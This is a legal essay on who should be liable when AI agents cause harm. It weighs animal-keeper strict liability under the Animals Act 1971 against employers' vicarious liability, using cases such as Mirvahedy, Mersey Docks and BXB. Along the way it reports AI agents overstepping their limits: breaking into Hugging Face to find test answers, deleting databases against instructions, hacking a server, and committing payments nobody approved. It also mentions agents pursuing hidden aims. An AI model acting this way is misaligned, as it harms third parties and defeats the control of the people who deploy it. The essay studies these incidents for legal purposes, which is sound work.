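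By three votes to two, the House of Lords chose the wider reading and held the Henleys liable. Horses normally bolt only in particular circumstances, so bolting fell within the words of condition (b). Lord Nicholls, in the majority, recognised that this reading would cover most of the dangerous behaviour typical of a species, since one can usually name the circumstances that provoke it. The dissenting judges, Lords Slynn and Scott, thought Parliament had not meant to make keepers strictly liable for the normal behaviour of normal animals.

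Lord Nicholls also set out the policy arguments on each side. People who choose to keep an animal they know to be dangerous in some circumstances should perhaps bear the loss when it causes harm. On the other hand, the ordinary risks of commonly kept animals may be "part of the normal give and take of life". He said Parliament, not the courts, had to choose between these arguments.

The Act does not define "animal", but no ordinary meaning of the word includes software. Judges might once have extended the common-law rules on animals to AI agents by analogy, but those rules no longer exist in England. A strict liability rule for agents based on the Act would therefore need new legislation. American judges still have the common-law rules and could in principle extend them to agents without legislation.

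### Proposals to treat machines as animals

The comparison is older than today's AI agents. Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed it in *Robots as Animals* (2009), a conference paper about liability when people live and work with robots. In 2010, a follow-up by Kelley and colleagues compared the approach across countries. Duffy and Hopkins applied it to self-driving cars in *Sit, Stay, Drive* (2013), comparing them to dogs because both are property and act without moment-to-moment direction from their owners.

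Krook (2026) suggests a new statute for AI agents based on the Animals Act. His paper, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, studies agents that plan crimes and hire people online to help carry them out, whether or not a user ordered the crime. He compares a user who releases an agent to someone who lets a wild animal loose, and would treat the user as the agent's keeper. The user would be liable after losing control of an agent they knew was dangerous, such as one without safeguards. But Krook requires knowledge even for a "dangerous species", which section 2(1) of the Act does not, so his version would give victims less protection.

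The argument has also spread outside law schools. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, proposed that whoever runs a model should be criminally and civilly liable for its actions. One reader replied that the rule for straying farm animals was the more natural analogy, because their owner pays for the damage but is not guilty of trespassing. Another said that a dog's owner should pay the medical bills when it bites someone, but that it would be absurd to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. The animal rule is attractive partly because a court can make the travel company pay for the deleted records without finding that anyone hacked the supplier.

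Others in the discussion rejected the comparison. One objected that an AI is a machine, and that the law does not impose strict liability for every machine malfunction. The post's author thought an AI agent was much more like an employee than a dog. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) argues the same in more detail and proposes applying the law of employers and employees instead.

Lior grants that the comparison is intuitive, since animals and AI systems are both unpredictable and neither can fully communicate with people. Her first main objection is that nobody can say whether a given system is wild or domestic. An autonomous weapon might count as wild, but a system with an innocent purpose can also behave unpredictably, and every AI system is "domesticated" in the sense that people trained it for a task. Her second is that people create AI systems to serve human purposes, while animals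 have needs and desires of their own.

The distinction between wild and domestic animals matters more than she thinks. In her view it adds little because both categories lead to strict liability, but the victim of a domestic animal has to prove what the keeper knew, and the man at the zoo lost his case because he could not prove it. For the travel company's supplier, the choice of category could decide the claim.

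### Who keeps the travel company's agent?

Under the *Animals Act 1971*, the supplier would start by identifying the keeper. The travel company does not own the model and probably has no copy of it. It pays for access to the model, which runs on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. If a statute for agents copied the definition in section 6(3), the developer would usually be the keeper, because it owns the model, and the travel company might not be a keeper.

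Krook, by contrast, treats the user as the keeper. This makes sense if "possession" means the power to direct the agent. The travel company chose the agent's task, much as someone who borrows a horse decides where to ride it. It also supplied the accounts and could switch the agent off. A legislature that wanted deployers to be keepers would have to say so, perhaps by defining the keeper as the person for whose purposes the agent is running.

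The company that runs the servers is a harder case. A stable that looks after other people's horses counts as a keeper because it possesses them. By the same reasoning, a cloud company would be a keeper of every agent on its machines, although it may not know what they are doing. The *Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976*, a licensing statute, defines keepers by possession but excludes people who hold an animal only for purposes such as veterinary treatment or transport. A statute for agents could exclude hosting companies in the same way. The forum post reaches a similar result by making the company that runs the model responsible even if someone else owns the hardware.

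An animal can have several keepers at once. Mulheron gives the example of *Flack v Hudson* (2001), in which a horse's owner arranged for another rider to exercise it. The horse bolted when a tractor approached, and the rider fell and died. The rider was a keeper because she had possession of the horse, but the Court of Appeal held that her estate could still sue the owner, who was also a keeper. The court saw no reason to prevent someone in possession of an animal from recovering damages from an owner who knew of the characteristic that made it dangerous.

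The travel company and the developer could likewise both be keepers, and the supplier could sue either. *Flack* would also help a deployer that was the victim, such as PocketOS, which lost its own database. PocketOS could sue the developer even though it had been using the agent at the time. The developer would reply that PocketOS had accepted the risk. That defence has defeated claims by experienced riders, and its success here would depend on how much PocketOS knew about the danger.

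The rule about the last keeper would be useful for agents that their users abandon. Krook quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who fears that agents may become like satellites that people launch and forget. If a business closed a project but left its agent running, the business would still be the agent's keeper.

### Wild, or tame with a known vice?

Next, the supplier would want to show that the agent belongs to a dangerous species, so that it would not have to prove knowledge. It would have trouble with the requirement that the species is not commonly domesticated, because agents exist to serve people and businesses use them every day. The experts' evidence about camels in *McQuaker* would apply well to agents.

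The meaning of "species" is also uncertain, since it could be all AI agents, all agents that write code, or one version of one model. Section 11 of the Act lets a species include a sub-species or variety, as the House of Lords noted in *Mirvahedy*, so a court could decide that agents in general are domestic but that a particular variety is not. The research models that broke into Hugging Face, whose usual refusals had been reduced, could be one such variety.

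Classifying a species is a question of law, as Mulheron notes, so judges can rely on one ruling about zebras for centuries. An AI model may be obsolete before an appeal court has classified it. In *Behrens*, the circus had trained its elephant to be gentle, but the court ignored the training because elephants are dangerous as a kind. A court could not ignore a model's training in the same way, because a model has no natural character apart from it.

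The case for treating agents as wild may also weaken as they become more common. Lior cites the legal theorist George Fletcher, whose work helps explain why keepers of wild animals are strictly liable. Someone who keeps a bear exposes the neighbours to a risk that they do not impose in return. In 2026, a supplier that uses no agents could say the same about the travel company. If nearly every business ran agents with access to other companies' systems, each would impose similar risks on the others, which would look more like Lord Nicholls's normal give and take.

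The supplier would therefore probably have to treat the agent as a domestic animal with a dangerous characteristic and satisfy the three conditions of section 2(2).

Condition (a) depends on how a court describes the harm. The travel company's agent had a 0.5% chance a year of destroying a supplier's records, which may be too low for the damage to be "reasonably to be expected". The supplier would do better to argue that any damage was likely to be severe. Mulheron describes a similar dispute in *Turnbull v Warrener* (2012), where an expert said that hundreds of people fall off horses every week without serious injury. Lord Justice Lewison pointed out that the answer changes if the question is about falling from a rearing horse onto a hard surface, with the horse landing on top. Similarly, most mistakes by an agent that corrects bookings are trivial, but they are likely to be severe if the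 agent has entered a supplier's live database and can delete its contents.

*Mirvahedy* makes condition (b) much easier to meet. If agents normally behave well but sometimes take drastic steps when something blocks their task, as PocketOS's agent did, they resemble a horse that bolts only when frightened. The majority's reading would cover such behaviour even if it was rare. In *Welsh v Stokes* (2007), a docile horse with no history of rearing reared on a road and fell on its rider. The stable was liable although most horses seldom rear, because rearing was still typical of horses in those circumstances.

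But the majority's reading might, oddly, exclude a danger that is always present. In *Mirvahedy v Henley and another*, Lord Nicholls imagined a cow that stumbles and falls on someone. The injury would probably be severe because cows are heavy, but all cows are heavy at all times, so the danger might fall outside condition (b). If a model made destructive errors at random, at the same low rate in every task, its developer could argue that condition (b) excluded them for the same reason, even though a flaw that appeared only when the agent was blocked would satisfy it.

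The American rule is narrower still. Section 23 requires a tendency abnormal for the animal's category, and it has no equivalent of the wording about particular circumstances on which *Mirvahedy* was decided. If all the leading agents sometimes delete things when blocked, the tendency is normal for agents and the supplier loses. The supplier could win only by showing that this model was worse than the others, or by persuading the court to define the category differently.

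### What a keeper knows about a copy

When an agent deletes a database, that is evidence about every copy of the same model, whereas a dog's bite is evidence about one dog. A reader of the forum post pointed out that most running instances of a model have the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Thousands of other businesses could have learned from the PocketOS founder's account that their own agents might delete data too.

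It is less clear whether deployers "knew" in the legal sense. Condition (c) in the English Act requires that the keeper or an employee in charge actually knew of the characteristic. A travel company whose staff never read about the PocketOS incident would not have learned of the characteristic from it. The American phrase "reason to know" is somewhat broader. It covers a person who has facts from which a reasonable person would infer the danger, but it does not oblige anyone to look for those facts.

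The supplier has a better argument that does not depend on any particular incident. English courts have held that a keeper need not know that the individual animal has done something similar before. It is enough to know that horses in general tend to behave that way at certain times, as Thompsons' *Horse rider's incompetence is part of strict liability terms under Animals Act* explains. If it becomes common knowledge among businesses that agents sometimes take drastic steps when blocked, every deployer will have the knowledge that condition (c) requires, even if its own agent has never taken such a step. That knowledge would have to be fairly specific, as the Singapore working group thought foresight must be in negligence, and a vague sense that agents are unpredictable would probably not be enough. In *Ford v Seymour-Williams* (2021), where a hunting horse reared and fell on its rider, the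 Court of Appeal gave guidance on how a keeper must know of the circumstances that bring out the characteristic, as Kennedys' *'Reining in' Mirvahedy v Henley* describes.

Proving those circumstances could be difficult. In a case reported by Civil Litigation Brief, a horse swerved on a training gallop and its rider fell. The judge found that the horse had seen or heard something, or thought it had, but the evidence did not justify a more specific finding, and the claim under the Act failed. Mirvahedy won without knowing what had frightened the Henleys' horses, but the horses' panic was obvious from their behaviour. With an agent, the supplier's only evidence that an obstacle had provoked the deletion might be the model's written reasoning, which is unreliable.

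When the developer updates a model, a court must also decide whether the deployer has the same animal or a different one. Animal law offers no guidance because animals do not change identity in this way. The same problem arose in the forum discussion when one participant suggested banning a model that broke the law, along with its close relatives, but conceded that the line between related and unrelated models would be arbitrary.

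Krook acknowledges that his proposal has a weakness, because an agent may never have behaved dangerously before, and a user would struggle to know that it was dangerous if misalignment is random and sporadic. Knowledge is easier to prove against a developer, which tests its models and receives reports from many customers. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, a team inside OpenAI had seen agents reaching the internet, though managers did not know this. Under condition (c), the managers' ignorance would not matter if the team was in charge of the agents, because the knowledge of an employee in charge counts as the keeper's.

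### The kind of harm

Even if the supplier has proved everything so far, it may still lose because of what the agent damaged. The Restatement's rules cover physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to land and tangible property. Under the English Act, damage "includes" death and injury, and Mulheron reports that claimants can also recover for property damage and for financial losses that follow from it, such as lost sales of ruined crops. Deleted records are not obviously property of this kind. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the supplier still has the problem of purely financial loss that it faced in negligence.

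The travel case is closer to straying livestock than to a bite. The agent entered somebody else's system and destroyed what it found there, as a cow might wander into a neighbour's field and eat the crops. Under section 4 of the *Animals Act 1971*, the possessor of straying livestock is liable for damage to the land and to property on it. The fence marks clearly where liability begins, and a court need not inquire into the animal's species or habits, or into what its possessor knew. A legislature could write a similar rule for agents that enter computer systems without permission, and could expressly include lost data. The rule would not help someone whom an agent had harmed in another way, such as by giving false information.

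Even if the suppliers won every claim, they might recover little. If each of the five sued a different business with $200,000 in assets and no insurance, together they would recover at most $1,000,000 of the $5,000,000 they had lost. The law on dangerous animals also addresses this problem, by requiring anyone who keeps a species listed in the 1976 Act to have a licence from the local authority and, as Mulheron notes, insurance against harm to others.

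### Breeders, sellers and developers

Breeders choose parents for temperament, so Lior goes too far when she writes that animals are born without human interference. But breeders cannot guarantee a dog's character, which depends heavily on how the owner raises it. It therefore makes sense for the law to focus on the person who lives with the animal, sees how it behaves and can put it on a lead.

The Animals Act has no special rule for breeders or sellers. A breeder who owns a puppy is its keeper, but stops being one when a buyer takes it home. Anyone the dog bites after that would need another claim against the breeder, such as negligence for knowingly selling a vicious dog without warning the buyer.

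American courts have disagreed about whether the seller of an animal is strictly liable, as the seller of a defective product would be. In *Anderson v Farmers Hybrid Companies* (1980), an Illinois court refused to apply that rule to the seller of diseased pigs. It reasoned that living creatures constantly develop and interact with their surroundings, so they have no fixed nature when they are sold. An Oregon court took the opposite view in *Sease v Taylor's Pets* (1985), which concerned a rabid pet skunk.

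The Illinois court's reasoning does not carry over well to AI models. A participant in the forum discussion observed that developers currently freeze a model's weights when they release it to customers. The travel company's instructions affect what the agent does but do not retrain the model. The model's tendencies are much closer to a fixed nature than a pig's health or a dog's temper, and the developer fixed them. The developer may not have intended every tendency or understood where it came from, but it can test the model before release and retrain it afterwards, whereas a breeder cannot retrain puppies that have gone to new homes.

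A rule that makes only the keeper liable therefore leaves out the developer, which has the most influence over the agent's character. One way to include the developer is to treat it as a second keeper. A breeder who sells a dog gives up ownership and possession, but a developer that gives customers access to a model over the internet keeps both. Its position is closer to that of the owner in *Flack*, who let someone else ride her horse, except that the developer has given thousands of customers access to the same model and has heard from many of them how it behaves.

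A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download is more like the breeder. Each business that runs the model on its own machines possesses its own copy, which the developer no longer controls. Under a definition like the Act's, the developer of a hosted model would probably be liable as a keeper, while a developer that released an identical model for download could argue that it was not, even though both had made the same choices about how the model behaves.

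## Employers' liability for employees applied to AI agents

Businesses give AI agents tasks, as they do employees, and Lior and the forum poster both thought employees were a better comparison than dogs. The rule for employers, respondeat superior, would also suit the travel company's supplier. Like the animal rules, it does not require proof that the defendant was careless. The type of loss matters less than under those rules, because the employer owes whatever the employee would owe, including financial loss if the employee's tort covers it.

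### The three elements

To hold an employer vicariously liable, the victim must prove that the wrongdoer was an employee or something close to one, that this person committed a tort, and that the tort had enough to do with the work. The employer's own conduct does not matter. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability*, a chapter for American law students, separates this claim from one for careless hiring, training or supervision, where the employer itself is at fault.

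Section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the usual American statement of the rule, treats a worker as an employee if the business they work for directs how they do the job, or has the right to direct it. Employees act within the scope of employment when they do assigned work or anything else under the employer's control. They act outside that scope when they follow an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Arizona's Supreme Court adopted this Restatement in 2012, making control the primary test in that state, according to the case note *Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering, Inc. and the Role of Control*.

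English courts first consider the relationship between the defendant and the wrongdoer, then the link between the wrong and the work. The leading recent case on the relationship is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants* (2020). Barclays required job applicants to have a medical examination, and 126 people alleged that the doctor, Gordon Bates, had sexually assaulted them during it. Bates had died, so they sued the bank. The Court of Appeal held Barclays liable, partly because the bank could direct what Bates did even if it did not direct how he did it, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. The Supreme Court disagreed. Bates had other patients and clients, charged a fee for each report and could turn work down, so he was in business on his own account. A client is not normally liable for an independent contractor's torts. Barclays had arranged his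 appointments and chosen the questions for his reports, but Lady Hale thought much the same would be true of window cleaners or auditors.

Three years later the court decided *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), in which a woman sued over a rape by an elder of her congregation. The elder was unpaid, but his role was akin to employment because he did assigned work that furthered the organisation's aims, within a hierarchy that could appoint and remove him. The claim failed because the rape was not closely enough connected with that role. The test is whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the wrongdoer had authority to do that a court can fairly regard it as done in the course of the job. The elder was not carrying out any of his duties at the time, and the court thought he had mainly abused his position as the woman's close friend.

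Older cases used the phrase "frolic of his own" for an employee's departure from his employer's business. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a servant driving his master's cart knocked down a pedestrian, possibly while going out of his way to visit a friend. The judge told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had gone out of his way while on the master's business, but not if he was on a frolic of his own. American lawyers still distinguish a detour from a frolic. A detour is a small departure from the job, and the employer is liable for harm the employee causes during it. The employer is not liable for harm caused during a frolic.

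In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968), Judge Henry Friendly gave a different reason for drawing the line where courts do. A Coast Guard ship was undergoing repairs in a floating drydock in Brooklyn. A seaman came back drunk one night and, for no apparent reason, turned some wheels on the dock wall that controlled valves, flooding the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its supports and part of the dock sank. The seaman had not been trying to serve the Coast Guard, but Friendly held the government liable because a business must answer for accidents characteristic of its activities. Bringing a crew to the dock meant that sailors would cross it at all hours, and one of them might well do some damage. If the seaman had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, the government would not have been liable, because any customer might do that.

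English judges have a similar idea, although they rarely need it to decide a case. In *BXB*, the UK Supreme Court described the core of vicarious liability as making whoever benefits from an activity bear the risk of wrongs committed in the course of it.

This enterprise-risk reasoning fits the example in which five suppliers each lose $1,000,000 in a year although everyone took reasonable care. If agents at 10,000 businesses destroy somebody's records a total of five times a year, such losses are characteristic of using agents. Spreading the losses over all the businesses would cost each one $500 a year.

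### The right to control how the work is done

The travel company told its agent what to achieve and left the method to the agent, so the agent looks like an independent contractor. If it is one, the supplier's claim fails unless the work is one of the few kinds for which a business remains liable no matter who does it. Yao (2026) makes this argument for American law in *Acting with AI*. Someone who asks an agent to arrange a speaking slot does not choose whom it contacts or what terms it proposes, so Yao compares that person to a contractor's client. Yao would hold liable whoever gave the agent such unlimited powers.

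But the Restatement refers to a *right* to control the work, and a business can have the right without the ability. A hospital can employ a surgeon whose operations none of its managers could perform. The travel company may give its agent instructions as detailed as which screen to open first. It can't be sure that the agent will follow them, but employers can't be sure that people will follow instructions either. If a court looked only at the travel company's authority over the agent, the agent would resemble a disobedient employee more than a contractor.

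The English test makes the contractor comparison harder still. In *BXB*, the court listed features that may show a relationship akin to employment:

- whether the worker receives payment in money or in kind;
- how integral the work is to the organisation;
- how far the defendant controls the worker;
- whether the work is for the defendant's benefit;
- how appointment and dismissal work;
- whether the role fits into a hierarchy.

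An agent that handles bookings all day does work that is integral to a travel company and solely for its benefit, and the company can dismiss it by cancelling a subscription. The agent is unpaid, but so was the Jehovah's Witness elder in BXB, whose role the Supreme Court still considered akin to employment. Most importantly, the agent has no business of its own. It cannot build up a list of clients, turn down a job or buy insurance, as Dr Bates, the independent contractor in Barclays, could.

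The developer sells the same service to thousands of customers and sets its own prices. A court that saw the developer as the one doing the work would therefore consider it an independent contractor, and the travel company would escape liability. The outcome depends largely on whether judges treat the agent as a worker or as the means by which the developer supplies a service. The usual legal view of software favours the second interpretation.

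### A tort that nobody committed

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons in which the agent consents to act for the principal. Software cannot consent, so an AI agent is not an agent in this sense. A comment to the Restatement calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and treats a program's malfunction like that of any other tool, even if nobody anticipated it. The comment dates from 2006, long before programs could plan a task, but it remains an obstacle for the supplier.

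An employer can be liable even when the victim has no claim against the employee. In *Schubert v August Schubert Wagon Company* (1928), a man driving for his employer carelessly injured his wife. New York did not then allow a wife to sue her husband, but its highest court let her sue his employer. The fact that an AI agent cannot be sued might therefore not prevent its deployer from being liable. The harder problem is that the husband broke a legal duty to drive carefully, whereas an AI agent has no legal duties to break.

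Lior would treat an AI system as a judgment-proof agent, one that cannot pay for the harm it causes, and have its human principal pay instead. She borrows the law professor Jack Balkin's comparison of such a system to the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, with a rabbi as the principal. In her view, the victim cannot guard against the agent, but the principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use it. The principal is also the only party to whom a regulator can give an incentive to do so.

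These are good reasons for making somebody pay, but the analogy is incomplete because the AI agent has committed no tort. When a penniless employee deletes a supplier's records, the employer pays because the employee has committed a wrong. Lior could answer that she wants strict liability, so that causing the harm is enough. But businesses often harm each other lawfully. If the travel company's agent found a cheaper supplier and the old one lost $1,000,000 in trade, nobody would expect the travel company to pay. A court needs a standard for distinguishing that loss from the harm caused by deleting records. It also needs to identify the principal. Lior's answer is whoever controls the AI, which is least helpful when control is divided.

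*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter (2025), proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, which would supply such a standard. The proposal's main aim is to have developers build agents that refuse to break the law even when users tell them to. But if an agent had a legal duty not to damage other people's data, deleting the supplier's records would breach that duty, and a court could hold the travel company liable for the breach. The agent would not need money or a right to appear in court, since the victim would sue the business.

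Applying employers' liability to AI agents would require a lot of new law. A legislature would have to decide which duties software can owe, and judges would have to decide what it means for software to intend something, because many torts require intent. These would be large changes to make only so that a victim could recover damages from the business behind the agent.

Under a simpler rule, a deployer's liability would depend on whether the act would have been a tort if a human employee had done it. An expert group advising the European Commission recommended something close to this in 2019. The group thought that a business using autonomous technology in place of human helpers should be as liable for the technology as it would be for the helpers. Courts would hold the technology to the human standard until it outperformed people, and would then compare it with similar technology that the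 business could be expected to use.

The supplier would not have to show that an AI system can owe duties, and it might also avoid the restriction on purely financial losses. An employee who entered the supplier's system without permission and wiped its records would probably have committed trespass to chattels, the American tort of deliberately interfering with someone's property. California's Supreme Court held in *Intel v Hamidi* (2003) that electronic messages are not a trespass unless they damage a computer system or impair how it works, but a deletion on this scale may well do so. The supplier could then claim against the travel company for a deliberate wrong, even though nobody at the company intended one.

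Comparing an agent to a human employee works less well when the agent does something no person could do. Suppose an agent checks a supplier's prices two million times in an hour and the supplier's website fails. Each check is harmless, and no employee could make so many, so it is hard to say what a reasonable employee would have done. A court would also have to infer intent from the agent's actions. But the rule is easy to apply to ordinary acts such as a break-in or a deletion, and it needs far less new law than creating legal duties for software would.

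The law must change somewhat if it is to cover harm of this kind when everyone was careful. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for and current law might hold nobody liable. The warning applies to wrongs that require an intent that perhaps no person had. It does not extend to every rogue agent, because a careless developer or deployer can still be liable in negligence.

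American state courts make much of their tort law themselves, so they could adopt the human comparison case by case. In England, where the Supreme Court has in recent years kept vicarious liability within its established limits, Parliament would probably have to act.

### Overzealous agents and agents on a frolic

If a court treated the travel company's agent as an employee and the deletion as a tort, the link between the deletion and the agent's work would be fairly easy to prove. The agent was trying to correct a booking, which was the job the company gave it, and it chose a terrible way to do it.

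Employers have long been liable for excesses of this sort, even ones they had forbidden. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers in writing not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled across the path of a rival bus and overturned it. The company was liable because he was doing his job, driving a bus to win passengers, even though he did it in a prohibited way. Under *Limpus*, the rules PocketOS gave its agent against destructive steps would not have protected PocketOS if the agent had deleted somebody else's database while carrying out its task.

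If a court can treat an AI agent as having a purpose at all, the agents in the other incidents were also serving the purposes of the person or company that used them, so section 7.07's exception for independent conduct would not apply. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find answers to the test that OpenAI had set them. In the Singapore group's hypothetical, Alice's agent hacked a server to get her into a class.

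The outcome would be different for an agent with a hidden aim of its own. *BXB* recounts an earlier case about the supermarket chain Morrisons, which gave an internal auditor its payroll data to pass to its external auditors. He secretly copied the data and published it online in revenge for being disciplined. Other employees whose details he had exposed sued Morrisons and lost, because he had been pursuing a personal vendetta. By the same reasoning, a deployer would not be liable to outsiders for an agent that used the deployer's accounts to pursue a goal the deployer had never given it, which is the kind of case that worries AI safety researchers most.

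*Bushey* offers a way to avoid that result. The seaman was not trying to serve the government, but he was the kind of hazard that a ship's crew brings to a dock. If hidden aims are a known hazard of AI agents, a business that uses agents has brought that hazard to everyone whose systems its agents can reach. This argument is harder to make under the Restatement, which emphasizes the employee's purpose, and under the English decision, which relied on the auditor's motive. An agent's purpose or motive would also be hard to prove, because a model's written reasoning is poor evidence of what it was pursuing.

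### Borrowed employees: developer or deployer?

So far this section has treated the travel company as the employer, but the developer trained the agent and still decides how it behaves. Courts faced a similar choice between two possible employers when one business lent a worker to another.

In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbour board hired out a crane and its driver to a firm that loaded and unloaded ships. The driver carelessly injured a man on the dock. The firm could tell the driver which cargo to lift and where to put it, but not how to work the controls, and he testified that he took no orders from anybody. The House of Lords held that the board, his regular employer, was liable. The hire contract stated that the driver would be the firm's employee, but the judges held that this did not settle who was liable to the injured man. A regular employer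 can shift liability to the hirer only by proving that control shifted as well, and the judges thought this would seldom happen.

The travel company is in much the same position as the firm that hired the crane. It told the agent which booking to correct, but the developer had determined through training how the agent would carry out tasks and respond to obstacles. Developers also keep some authority over an agent in use. OpenAI, for example, publishes a Model Spec that ranks the company's own rules above instructions from businesses and users. On these facts, *Mersey Docks* favours holding the developer liable. If the developer's terms of service made the travel company responsible for everything the agent did, that would affect the two companies' rights against each other but would not determine which of them was liable to the supplier.

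A deployer that controls how an agent does its work could be solely liable for the harm it causes. In *Hawley v Luminar Leisure* (2006), a doorman punched a customer outside a nightclub. A security firm employed him, but the club's managers had directed him closely for a long time, and the Court of Appeal held that the club had become his employer for the purposes of liability. A business that gives its agent detailed procedures, sets its permissions and corrects its work every day would be in a similar position to the club.

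Until *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), English courts assumed that only one employer could be vicariously liable for a worker's negligence. In that case, a contractor installing air conditioning in a factory had brought in a fitter and his mate from another company. The mate crawled through ducting and broke a sprinkler pipe, which flooded the factory. A supervisor working for the contractor was overseeing the job and the fitter was there too, and either could have stopped the mate. The Court of Appeal held both companies vicariously liable.

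The two judges gave different reasons. Lord Justice May asked who had been entitled, and perhaps obliged, to control the mate so as to prevent the accident. Lord Justice Rix asked whether the mate was so much a part of both businesses that both should be liable for what he did. The Supreme Court later preferred Rix's approach when it held two Catholic organisations both liable for abuse by the same teachers.

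Both approaches suit an AI agent better than choosing one employer does. Each company had some control over the harm, since the travel company could have limited the agent's access or stopped it, and the developer could have made it less likely to delete anything unasked. The agent is also part of both businesses, because it does the travel company's daily work and is the developer's product. Under either approach, the supplier could claim its whole $1,000,000 from the developer, instead of the $200,000 that the travel company can pay, and leave the two companies to divide the loss.

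The comparison has weaknesses. The board's driver was indisputably its employee before it lent him to anyone, but a developer selling access to software would deny that it ever employed the agent. The supplier also cannot rely on the developer's wealth, because in *BXB* the Supreme Court said that a defendant's greater ability to pay does not justify extending vicarious liability beyond its proper limits. A developer that publishes its model's weights is more like a manufacturer that sold the crane than a harbour board that lent it with a driver.

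### Sorting cases by the record of what the agent did

To decide whether the developer or the deployer is liable, a court needs to know when the agent departed from what its user wanted. Yao thinks courts can learn this from interaction logs, which are timestamped records of instructions, tool use and approvals, and can then assign liability mostly under existing doctrines.

The framework draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people acting together, in which each person intends the joint activity, their plans fit together and they adjust to each other. AI agents imitate this well enough that users trust them and supervise them less, though Yao does not claim that the agents really act this way. Harm tends to follow when the imitation fails.

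When an AI is used purely as a tool, a person directs every step, as with a calculator or a search engine. If the tool is defective, the ordinary law on defective products and inadequate warnings applies.

Collaborative planning takes two forms. When an agent chooses how to reach a goal that a person has set, Yao applies the test that separates employees from independent contractors. The second form is a person carrying out what an AI recommends, which Yao compares to a professional relying on a consultant. In *Mata v Avianca* (2023), for example, lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Liability in this second form depends on whether the system disclosed its uncertainty and whether the professional checked its advice.

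In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the user's goal with another one without asking. Yao treats this as a frolic, so the user is not liable. Yao would instead hold the developer strictly liable for designing a system that could drift without checking back with the user.

Courts would classify the harmful step, not the whole incident, by looking in the log for answers to four questions:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
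- Does a chain of recorded subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one or one affecting outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

One of Yao's examples comes from a *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. The payment was a means to the goal he had set, so this is collaborative planning even though the result was unwelcome. Heyneman had not approved the payment, and Yao would hold responsible whoever let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent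 general authority to spend, he might share the blame.

In the travel case, if the log showed that the agent deleted the records to clear a duplicate booking, the deletion would count as collaborative planning, and the travel company's liability would depend on whether it had controlled or knowingly approved the deletion. If nothing in the log connected the deletion with the booking error, it would count as drift, and only the developer would be liable. Both results protect a travel company that gave a vague instruction and approved nothing, which gives companies an incentive to do the same. But the company also supplied the accounts the agent used to reach the supplier, and under Yao's scheme a deployer that grants unlimited powers can be liable for failing to restrict them.

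Yao's treatment of drift stretches the old doctrine of frolic, under which the employee is still liable for the harm even though the employer is not. When an AI agent drifts, the victim has a claim only against the developer, and that claim depends on product liability law. If a court held that the developer's software was not a product, or that its design was not defective, the victim could be left with nobody to sue. *Bushey* also shows that an employer can be liable even when the employee was not serving any purpose of the employer's.

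Yao acknowledges that the companies most likely to be sued also keep the logs. Yao would let courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, and draw conclusions against whichever company controlled them. That would help a supplier with no access to the other companies' systems. No court has yet used the framework, and Yao accepts that it cannot compensate a victim when the liable party has no money.

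### *Mobley v Workday*

An American court has allowed an agency claim over AI to go forward, though under discrimination law and against a company rather than its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023. According to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), employers had rejected him for more than 100 jobs he applied for through Workday's platform, often within minutes.

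In January 2024 the court dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an "employment agency", but let him try again, according to the law firm Proskauer. He then argued that Workday was the employers' agent, and on 12 July 2024 the court allowed that theory to proceed. It held that an agent may be liable as an employer if employers have delegated to it functions they traditionally perform, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). Mobley could pursue his claim that the software disproportionately harmed protected groups, but not his claims of intentional discrimination.

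The software's role mattered to that decision. Another firm, Epstein Becker Green, quotes the court as finding that the software, as Mobley described it, was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying employers' criteria "in a rote way."

The ruling treats Workday, rather than its software, as the "agent", so it does not make employers liable for software as if it were an employee. Workday is a company that can own money and be sued, so the missing tort causes no difficulty. Mobley also seeks to hold a supplier liable for work that businesses handed over to it, whereas respondeat superior makes a business liable for its worker. The case rests on federal discrimination statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, so it gives the travel company's supplier no claim in tort. The ruling may still influence judges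 in tort cases, because the court refused to treat a developer as the maker of a passive tool when its product was taking part in decisions.

Workday argues that its customers are in control. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes filings of 10 November 2026 in which the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, and that recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. The equivalent argument for a harbour board would be that the hirers chose the cargo.

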